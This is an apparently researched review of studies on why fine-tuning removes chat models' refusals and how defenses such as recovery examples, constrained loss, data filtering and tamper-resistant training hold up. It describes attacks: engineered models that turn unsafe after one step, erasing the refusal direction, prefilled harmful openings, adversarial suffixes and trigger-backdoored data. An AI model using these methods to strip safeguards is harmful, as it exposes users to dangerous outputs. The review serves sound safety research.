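The proof shows only that such networks exist. To build working examples, the researchers trained two chat models to be safe initially but unsafe after one training step on 32 Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of safe replies on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, before and after a single step on different harmless data.

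| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama 3.2 3B | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral 7B | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral 7B | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The trap also worked with Dolly, a different collection of instructions, but hardly at all with mathematics problems. It failed when the researchers built it for a learning rate ten times smaller.

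The ordinary models barely changed, so a hidden trap of this kind does not explain why normal refusals are easy to remove. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such fragility can arise unintentionally, though *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a blog post about the work, calls that unlikely. A repaired model that refuses every harmful request on a test list may still be much easier to break than the original. Testers could discover this only by training the model further or inspecting its weights.

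The theorem also applies in reverse, because the forbidden answers can be anything, including refusals. For a model that never refuses, there must be another with identical outputs that starts to refuse a given request after one step. A reader commenting on the blog post asked whether developers could make dangerous capabilities fragile in the same way, so that tampering would destroy them. The reply was that a similar approach should work but might also stop well-meaning users from fine-tuning the model.

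## What changes inside the model

Fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on a few others can sometimes restore them. One possible explanation is that the model still recognizes harmful requests and has lost only the link between recognizing them and refusing. Studies of models' weights and internal activity provide good evidence that recognition survives fine-tuning on harmless data, but weaker evidence that it survives fine-tuning on harmful data.

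Some experiments only compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show that a difference caused the loss of refusals. In others, researchers change one thing inside the model and check whether refusals return, which is causal evidence. Most of the main results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones.

### A few strong patterns in the gradient

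A model stores its weights in large matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a matrix of the same size. *Singular value decomposition* splits that gradient into a sum of simple patterns:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each pattern responds to one direction *v* in the input and changes the matrix's output along one direction *u*. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a training step changes the matrix mainly in a few ways.

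Zhang and colleagues, who repaired models with a single safety example, calculated how much of the safety gradient's "energy" (the sum of the squared singular values) its strongest patterns hold:

| Strongest patterns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A matrix in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 patterns, so 20 of them are about half a percent. Some of this concentration is automatic, because each word fragment in a text adds at most one pattern to the gradient. An example with 40 fragments can't produce more than 40 patterns, whatever its subject. Zhang and colleagues say that safety gradients are the most concentrated, but they give no figures for other kinds of text.

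They also compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient over all their safety examples. Their measure of overlap is 0 if the two gradients share no output directions and 1 if the directions of one all lie within those of the other. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across three general refusals and four models. This could explain why one safety example can replace many.

The overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance, which depends on how many directions Zhang and colleagues kept. They don't report that number. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected overlap between two random sets of directions as the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.005 for 20 directions and 0.73 for 3,000, which is nearly as high as the lowest published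 value.

Their experiment with the weights is more convincing. They took the gradient of a safety example, kept only its *k* strongest patterns, and subtracted them from the damaged model's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

With α = 1, this is a single step of plain gradient descent with the weaker patterns left out. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 patterns were enough to restore safety to its level before the harmful fine-tuning, although their appendix describes a near-complete recovery at 50. Either result is causal evidence that a small change to the weights can restore refusals, but it doesn't show that the harmful fine-tuning made an equally small change.

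### Are harmful gradients the opposite?

Zhang and colleagues also write that the main safety directions are "nearly opposite to the harmful gradients", but they don't present a measurement of this. In the simplest case, with only two possible one-word replies, it has to be true. Let *s* be the probability of refusing and *z* its log-odds. The gradients of the loss on a refusal and on a harmful answer are then

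$$\nabla(-\log s) = -(1-s)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla(-\log(1-s)) = s\,\nabla z$$

If a model can only refuse or comply, the gradients for those two replies always point in exactly opposite directions. This is true of any choice between two replies, so it isn't specific to safety. Real replies contain many more words, and each word adds components to the gradient that have little to do with refusing, so the gradients of whole replies may be far from opposite.

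*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the angle between the gradients of the user's data and the safety data when a quarter of the user's examples were harmful. It reports the angle as cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed negative throughout training, so the gradients conflicted, though they were not necessarily close to opposite. When the researchers removed the conflicting part of each update, the model stayed safe, which suggests that the conflict causes at least some of the damage.

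Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety behavior even when the data's gradients bear little resemblance to those of harmful data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. Attacks then succeeded 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 63 to 83% after fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples.

### A bound that leaves out model size

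Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why their repair takes about equally long in small and large models. Let *L* be the loss on the safety data and *L*\* its lowest possible value. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Limited curvature.** Near each step, a matrix *H* bounds how sharply the loss curves. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its *effective rank*, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most *r*.
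- **No flat spots.** The gradient can't fade while the loss is still high: ½‖∇*L*‖² ≥ μ(*L* − *L*\*) for some positive μ.
- **Small steps.** Training uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate η of at most 1/(ℓ*r*).

Each step then shrinks the remaining loss by a factor of at least 1 − μη. With the largest allowed learning rate, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the minimum is

$$t = O\!\left(r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{L(\theta_0)-L^*}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

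The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The severity of the attack affects the bound only through the starting loss, which is inside the logarithm. Doubling that loss from 100ε to 200ε raises the bound by only 15%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Llama-2 models damaged with 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples all recovered within ten epochs.

However, the bound's independence from model size doesn't depend on low rank. The standard analysis of gradient descent, under the same assumptions about ℓ and μ, gives the same bound without the factor *r* and allows larger steps. With an effective rank of 20, the theorem's bound on the number of steps to convergence is 20 times the standard one. Model size could still have an indirect effect under either analysis, because ℓ and μ may differ between small and large models.

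The theorem also concerns only the loss on the training data, so it can't explain why learning one refusal leads a model to refuse other harmful requests. The theorem applies in the same way to an attack, where harmful answers replace the refusals, so it gives no reason to expect removal to be faster than restoration.

### Sensitivity in the last layer

A model may depend heavily on some of its weights and hardly at all on others. *Fisher information* measures this sensitivity. For a set of requests with replies, researchers often estimate it as

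$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

where *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of one reply. If the weights move a distance *a* along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the model's output probabilities shift by about ½λ*a*². A larger eigenvalue means that the same movement has a larger effect.

Guo and colleagues estimated *F* for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 safety examples and 100 questions from SciQ, a science test. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 27% for SciQ. This supports the idea that refusing depends on relatively few directions. Unlike the gradient measurements, it includes a comparison with another task.

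Extra safety training then reduced the sensitivity of refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it again at the end of the network, while it kept falling in the middle layers. In one matrix of the last layer, sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for SciQ. The researchers think the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which they call "routing", breaks at the end of the network.

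The factor of 11.2 is a correlation, and some of it may reflect the loss of refusals. The estimate always uses a refusal as the target reply, so in the one-word example above it is proportional to (1 − *s*)². If the probability of refusing falls from 95% to 5%, the estimate grows 361 times even if each weight influences *z* exactly as much as before. The true Fisher information averages over the replies the model itself would give, so it is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is the same at 95% and 5%. The drop in the probability of refusing doesn't by itself explain why the rise was limited to the last layers.

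The fine-tuning also damaged general knowledge more than you would expect from the SciQ sensitivity. The same kind of training on 100 examples reduced SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% in a Llama model trained for that test. The Llama model with the most safety training fell from 63.1% to 47.2% on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Qwen2.5's MMLU score fell less, from 73.7% to 68.7%.

### Reading and swapping internal states

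Every layer of a model produces a hidden state, but the model converts only the last one into scores for the next word. A *logit lens* applies the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see which words would score highest if the model stopped there.

Guo and colleagues used this method on the first word of replies to harmful requests. At each layer, they took the highest score of any refusal word and subtracted the highest score of any word on their list of compliance words. In the aligned model, this difference became positive near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This observation doesn't show which layers caused the change.

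To test causes, they ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same requests and copied the hidden state after one layer from one model into the other. This is called *activation patching*. They measured its effect as the share of the difference between the two models that the copied state carried over:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

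The refusal margin, *m*, is the average margin of refusal words over compliance words. Copying the aligned model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of this margin. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model made the aligned model's margin negative.

Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the final layer controls the switch from refusal to compliance. The intervention is causal, but the result is almost unavoidable because only a rescaling and the conversion to word scores follow the last layer. The final state therefore almost completely determines the next word, and copying it would restore nearly all of the margin even if the damage had happened in the first layer.

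Copying the states from earlier layers had less effect, and the effect grew with depth. This suggests that later layers contribute to the change. It doesn't rule out earlier ones, because the researchers copied the state at only one position, and later layers also use the states at other positions, which still came from the fine-tuned model.

The margin also covers only the first word of the reply, where aligned models may concentrate much of their safety behavior. When the same team began replies with a fixed refusal, attack success rates fell without training. This causal evidence from complete replies shows that a fine-tuned model will often continue a refusal once the reply has begun with one.

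### Does the model still recognize harm?

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* provides the best test of whether models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell harmful from harmless requests using an aligned model's hidden states. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on harmless data.

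The probes read the hidden states at the end of the user's request and at the last position before the answer begins. At the end of the request, they worked as well in every fine-tuned model as they had before fine-tuning. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, they scored the harmful one higher at least 99.8% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

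Just before the answer, the two groups of requests moved closer together. The median model with weakened refusals kept 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for models that had kept their refusals. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained. The requests a model complied with had also moved furthest toward the harmless side.

One request asked Llama 3.1 8B for instructions on robbing a bank. Just before the answer, the request scored 1.02 on a scale where the aligned model averages 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. The score fell to 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the model complied. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the score was 1.01 and the model refused.

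These results are correlational, and the researchers make no causal claim. A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Some of the near-perfect accuracy came from drawing the harmful and harmless requests from different sources. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

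The results support the idea that the models still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that this recognition is less likely to lead to refusal. They don't support the idea that the damage is confined to the last layer, since the change just before the answer was visible by the middle of the network in five of the eight models.

Harmful fine-tuning may affect the model's recognition of harmful requests more. Lee and colleagues also applied an unchanged probe just before the answer in models fine-tuned on up to 100 harmful examples. The probe still mostly scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, but its original cutoff no longer separated the two.

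*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which covers harmful fine-tuning for code generation, reports a larger internal change. In five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 52–92% to 3–7%. The directions that represented harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4 degrees, so a reading along the old direction would pick up only about 58% of a signal along the new one. The models may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, since the information may have moved, but the result suggests that an attack can change a model's internal representations as well as its output.

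### No separate place for safety

Ponkshe and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters each, for a part used only for safety and found none. If refusals depended on such a part, a provider could protect it during fine-tuning.

Researchers identified the directions in which alignment had changed the models' weights most, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. For both kinds of training, keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part. The directions therefore seem to be important for learning in general.

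They also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in the alignment directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. The weight change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from mathematics training than with the change from alignment.

This is consistent with the finding that safety gradients are concentrated, because a small set of directions can serve many purposes. The measure of overlap also ignores sign, so if harmful training exactly reversed a safety update, the two changes would count as overlapping completely.

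Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap between the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. A probe could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart accurately, because two groups of points can spread out along the same directions and have different centers. But the overlap makes it less likely that a provider could protect refusals by blocking changes to a few directions without affecting other learning.

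### Writing the refusal direction back

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, published in November 2026, describes a weight edit called SPECTRA. The researchers started with the original aligned model and subtracted its average hidden state for harmless prompts from its average for harmful ones. They repeated this at many layers and positions to get a set of candidate directions. They then chose one that reduced refusals of harmful requests when removed and caused refusals of harmless requests when added.

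Let *r* be this refusal direction and *W* a weight matrix in one layer of the fine-tuned model. The edit is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \Pi W$$

Π keeps only the output directions that are most active when the model processes harmful prompts. If the matrix used to produce output *h*, it now produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\, r$$

The edit strengthens the refusal signal in proportion to its existing strength, so it should have little effect on harmless requests. Most of that selectivity probably comes from *r*, because Π kept half to three quarters of all directions in the Llama models.

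The researchers tested SPECTRA on public models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit. The last column gives the rates for requests with an *adversarial suffix*, a string of characters chosen by a search program to make the model comply.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests in the model's field | With adversarial suffix |
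|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.78% → 11.56% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.45% → 7.05% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.44% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.83% → 7.04% | 66% → 1% |

The edit caused these improvements, but "restoring" describes only some of them. Four of the five models already refused almost all plain harmful requests. The paper gives no rates for the original models on these tests, so some of the gains may go beyond what fine-tuning had removed. No deliberate attack had removed refusals from any of the five models.

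Wrongful refusals changed by between −0.8 and 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 Alpaca prompts, though few of those sound dangerous.

Measurements on the medical Llama model are also evidence against an explanation based only on the last layer. At layer 13 of 32, where SPECTRA makes its edit, the output along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost none of that loss came from layer 13's own weights, so it must have started in earlier layers. The edit amplifies the weakened signal at layer 13 rather than repairing the layers that weakened it.

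### Is refusal a small switch?

If a small mechanism controls refusals and the model's knowledge of harm stays intact, removing and restoring safety behavior should both take few examples, because neither an attacker nor a defender would have to teach the model what is harmful.

As this account predicts, editing the refusal direction can make a model refuse less or more. In 2024, Andy Arditi and others erased the direction from aligned models' weights, which largely stopped the models from refusing. SPECTRA strengthens the direction, which increases refusals. These results are causal evidence that a small change can have either effect, and neither edit requires training on harmful or safe replies.

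The account also fits Kim and Kim's prompting experiment, in which a pretrained model refused most harmful requests without being trained to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* cites other researchers' finding that pretrained models already represent harmfulness internally.

The account is weakest for heavy attacks. After 1,000 harmful examples, the one-example repair worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but failed when Li, He and colleagues reran it. If the rerun is right, flipping a switch back is not always enough. The attack may have disturbed the model's representation of harm, or it may have trained the model to comply so strongly that a short repair can't overcome it.

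Probes could help distinguish these explanations. If the representation of harm is damaged, a newly trained probe should do worse on models that resist repair than on models that recover. It should do equally well on both if only the switch has moved. None of these teams reports that comparison. They also don't report probing a successfully repaired model, which could help show whether its refusals again depend on recognizing harm.

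## Whether different training changes the counts

If refusals are easy to remove because of how developers teach them, a different training method should make them harder to remove. Researchers have varied the safety data, the stage at which a model first learns from it, and the settings of the later fine-tuning. Some of these changes prevent most of the accidental loss of refusals, but few offer much protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples unless the defender also controls that fine-tuning.

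### More safety data

Guo and colleagues gave their Llama and Qwen models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The requests came from a public collection of harmful prompts, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals. Either amount lowered the attack success rate to 0%, from 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. The table shows the rates after the team then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca or Dolly.

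| Extra safety examples | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| About 10,000 | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

Using 40 times as many safety examples lowered the rate by 26 percentage points for Llama after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but by 5 to 12 points in the other three cases. In all four cases, the models with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than those with none, and it is unclear why. The larger set also reduced Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 63.1% before any later fine-tuning.

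Preference training did not help either. A Llama model that Guo and colleagues aligned with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and to 67.9% after 5,000.

All the models in the table above had already had safety training from Meta or Alibaba, so the total amounts of safety data differed by much less than a factor of 40. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues avoided this problem in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) by starting with the pretrained Llama 2 7B. They trained it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,700 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 attack, on 16,000 dialogue summaries or on Alpaca. The table below shows the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier rated unsafe.

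| Safety examples | Before | After 100 harmful examples | After dialogue summaries | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 55.7% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 76.3% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 41.3% |
| 7,700 | 3.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% | 32.3% |

The 7,700 safety examples initially made the model 60 percentage points safer than the one with no safety data. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, it was 11 points safer, about a fifth of the original benefit. About two fifths of the benefit remained after fine-tuning on the harmless datasets.

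More safety data therefore slows accidental loss somewhat, but 100 harmful examples still undid most of the effect of 7,700 safety examples. Hsiung and colleagues did not test fewer than 100, so their results don't show whether more safety data raises the minimum number of harmful examples an attacker needs.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. (Models produce text one *token*, a word or word fragment, at a time.) Llama-2-7b-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful test instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made it start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

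The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product small by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the opening token. If that falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, but once the model has begun it, the model would continue as readily as before. Llama-2-7b-Chat behaved much like this. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, 57.0%.

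Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than how to begin a refusal. Human-written example refusals decline from the first words, so they don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model learns from scores on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

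If refusals depend on a few tokens, an attacker only has to change the probabilities of those tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest gradients on the first few tokens of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The same shortcut could help a defender, since a short repair may only need to restore the opening.

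### Teaching a model to stop partway

To make refusals less dependent on the opening, Qi, Panda and colleagues wrote 256 *safety recovery examples*. Each contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time during training, the refusal directly follows the request. Otherwise, 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer come first, so the model learns to break off and refuse. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on these examples for ten epochs, together with ordinary Alpaca requests that the original model had answered.

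The new model gave harmful content 2.8% of the time when the researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, and 4.5% of the time when they supplied 40. But a version trained with at most five inserted tokens gave harmful content 41.8% of the time when they supplied 40.

The next table uses attack success rates to show how the original and retrained models held up under later fine-tuning. The last column shows a different defense, in which the researchers left the original model unchanged and altered the loss used in fine-tuning.

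| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | Trained on recovery examples | Original model, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| 100 obedient-assistant examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
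| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Only 256 recovery examples prevented nearly all of the accidental loss, which suggests that the content of safety data matters more than its amount, at least for accidental loss. The evidence would be stronger if the team had also reported these tests for a model trained on 256 ordinary refusals, because part of the gain may come from the extra safety training itself.

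The recovery examples protected the model much less against deliberate attacks. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the retrained model still gave fully harmful answers to more than half of the instructions. That attack lasted 25 epochs, or about 50 steps. The researchers don't report results for fewer examples or steps, so the retrained model might be more resistant to a smaller attack.

### Holding the opening in place

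The constrained loss compares the model with its aligned starting point at every token. For token *t* of a training answer, let Δ be the log-probability the aligned model gives it minus the log-probability the current model gives it. The loss for that token is

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta_t \Delta_t}\right)$$

Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight of 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the current model makes the token more probable than the aligned model did. A larger β makes it shrink faster. Once a token has become ten times more probable, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2 but 0.89 with β = 0.1.

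Qi, Panda and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so fine-tuning could change most of an answer freely but could hardly change its opening. With β at 0.1 for every token, the attack success rate after 100 harmful examples was 86.2%. With β at 2 for every token, it was 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn mathematics from later data. It scored 2.1% in mathematics, compared with 37.4% under the uneven setting and 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

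With this defense, which uses no safety examples, 100 harmful examples were no longer enough to remove most refusals. But it works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning.

### Safety data unlike the later task

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether safety training lasts longer when its examples differ from the data used in later fine-tuning. To measure similarity, they compared the model's final hidden state for each safety example with its hidden states for the later task. They aligned models on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, choosing either the most similar to the task, the least similar, or a random set.

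The less similar safety examples usually gave safer models after fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama 2 7B's rate of unsafe replies after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 39.7% with the least similar examples and 44.7% with the most similar. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, the rates were 35.7% and 39.0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the least similar safety examples gave the higher rate, 69.7% compared with 67.0%.

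The abstract gives a maximum difference of 10.33 percentage points. This matches the result for Llama 2 13B after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, where the rate was 80.3% with the most similar safety data and 70.0% with the least similar. Part of that difference may have existed before fine-tuning, since the 13B models aligned on the most similar data started with an average rate of 16.7%, compared with 10.3% for the least similar. The 7B models started at almost the same rate, and the differences between them were smaller.

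Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on three sets of ordinary instructions. The attack success rate was 16.0% after Dolly, 18.5% after Alpaca and at most 0.2% after ORCA, although ORCA was the most similar of the three to a public set of safety data. This doesn't refute Hsiung and colleagues, because the two studies measured similarity differently and all three similarity scores here were close to zero. But it suggests that similarity to safety data can't by itself predict which datasets do damage.

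Even if the effect is real, it is small, and a developer rarely knows what a future customer will train on. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep several aligned models and offer each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's data. They also recommend keeping safety data private so attackers can't look for similar examples.

### Safety during pretraining

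Developers can add safety data during pretraining, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests when to start. With the usual way of sampling a model's output, models were safest after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics if the safety data had entered after roughly 20% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different way of generating replies, including safety data from the beginning worked best.

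Waiting to introduce safety data may help because the model first learns from general harmless text, which gives it a better basis for learning from the safety data. The result suggests that the timing of safety training affects how well it lasts. It concerns accidental loss of safety behavior, so it doesn't tell us how many harmful examples such a model could withstand.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for about 10,000 gradient steps.

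The filtered models resisted this attack better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. The attack used about 80,000 distinct examples, far more than the ten that removed refusals in 2023, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Collecting it can be expensive. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. Computing was much less of an obstacle, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

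However, these models had never learned to refuse anything. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34% (guessing would give 25%). The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, and none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering also protects refusals by attacking two smaller chat models that other researchers had trained, one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After five epochs on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained several examples of harmful answers.

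O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise *knowledge*, which appears in only a small number of documents, but works less well against *propensities*, such as a willingness to attempt any request, which don't require specific facts. The evidence on refusals comes from attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models that used far more than ten examples. This test therefore couldn't show whether a filtered model would resist a small attack for longer than an ordinary one.

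Filtering does little to change the small number of examples needed to remove refusals. But it makes removing them less useful to the attacker, since a model that no longer refuses still can't explain something it never learned. This only works for subjects a developer can leave out. A model needs to know a good deal about fraud or burglary, for example, to give ordinary advice on preventing them.

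### Tamper-resistant training

After pretraining, developers can also train a model to resist fine-tuning attacks. In tamper-resistant training, or TAR, they simulate these attacks and adjust the weights to make the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the method and tested it against 26 attacks on biological knowledge and 24 each on chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these attacks defeated earlier safeguards. TAR did better, although the attacks ran for only 500 steps by default.

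In the original tests, TAR's resistance already varied when the attacker used methods like LoRA or learning rates that the simulated attacks had not included. O'Brien and colleagues report that two later evaluations found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models noticeably less fluent and capable. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate.

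Instead of filtering, the researchers used *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. In tests without fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did. But the knowledge soon returned when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text.

Whether a defense appears to resist fine-tuning depends heavily on how long the test attack lasts. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier papers with attacks that try to recover biological knowledge. Across these papers, the longest attack ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and in four of them it was 20 steps or fewer. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in this field, because researchers choose different attacks and measures. It offers a common test and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight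 models, including some with special defenses.

So far, there is little evidence that tamper-resistant training reliably raises the number of harmful examples an attacker needs. Most tests of this training measure suppressed knowledge, so they are weak evidence about refusals.

### Gentler fine-tuning

Developers can also change the method they use for the later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca using LoRA, full-parameter fine-tuning or ASAM, which also updates all the weights but favors solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%.

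| Method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

Full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by almost 14 percentage points, so the training was evidently too aggressive. With LoRA, the same 100 examples harmed neither refusals nor the test score. The finding that 100 ordinary examples can undo safety training therefore partly reflects harsh training settings.

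Harsh training settings don't fully explain the loss of refusals. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the model lost only about three points on MMLU but answered almost half of the harmful requests, so its refusals were more fragile than its general knowledge. The effect varied between models, and the same training raised Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the accidental loss of safety behavior. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each step, and added epochs so that slower training still had time to work. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7b-Chat, measured by searching its responses for refusal phrases.

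| Fine-tuning data | Standard settings | Best settings | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Obedient-assistant examples | 45.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

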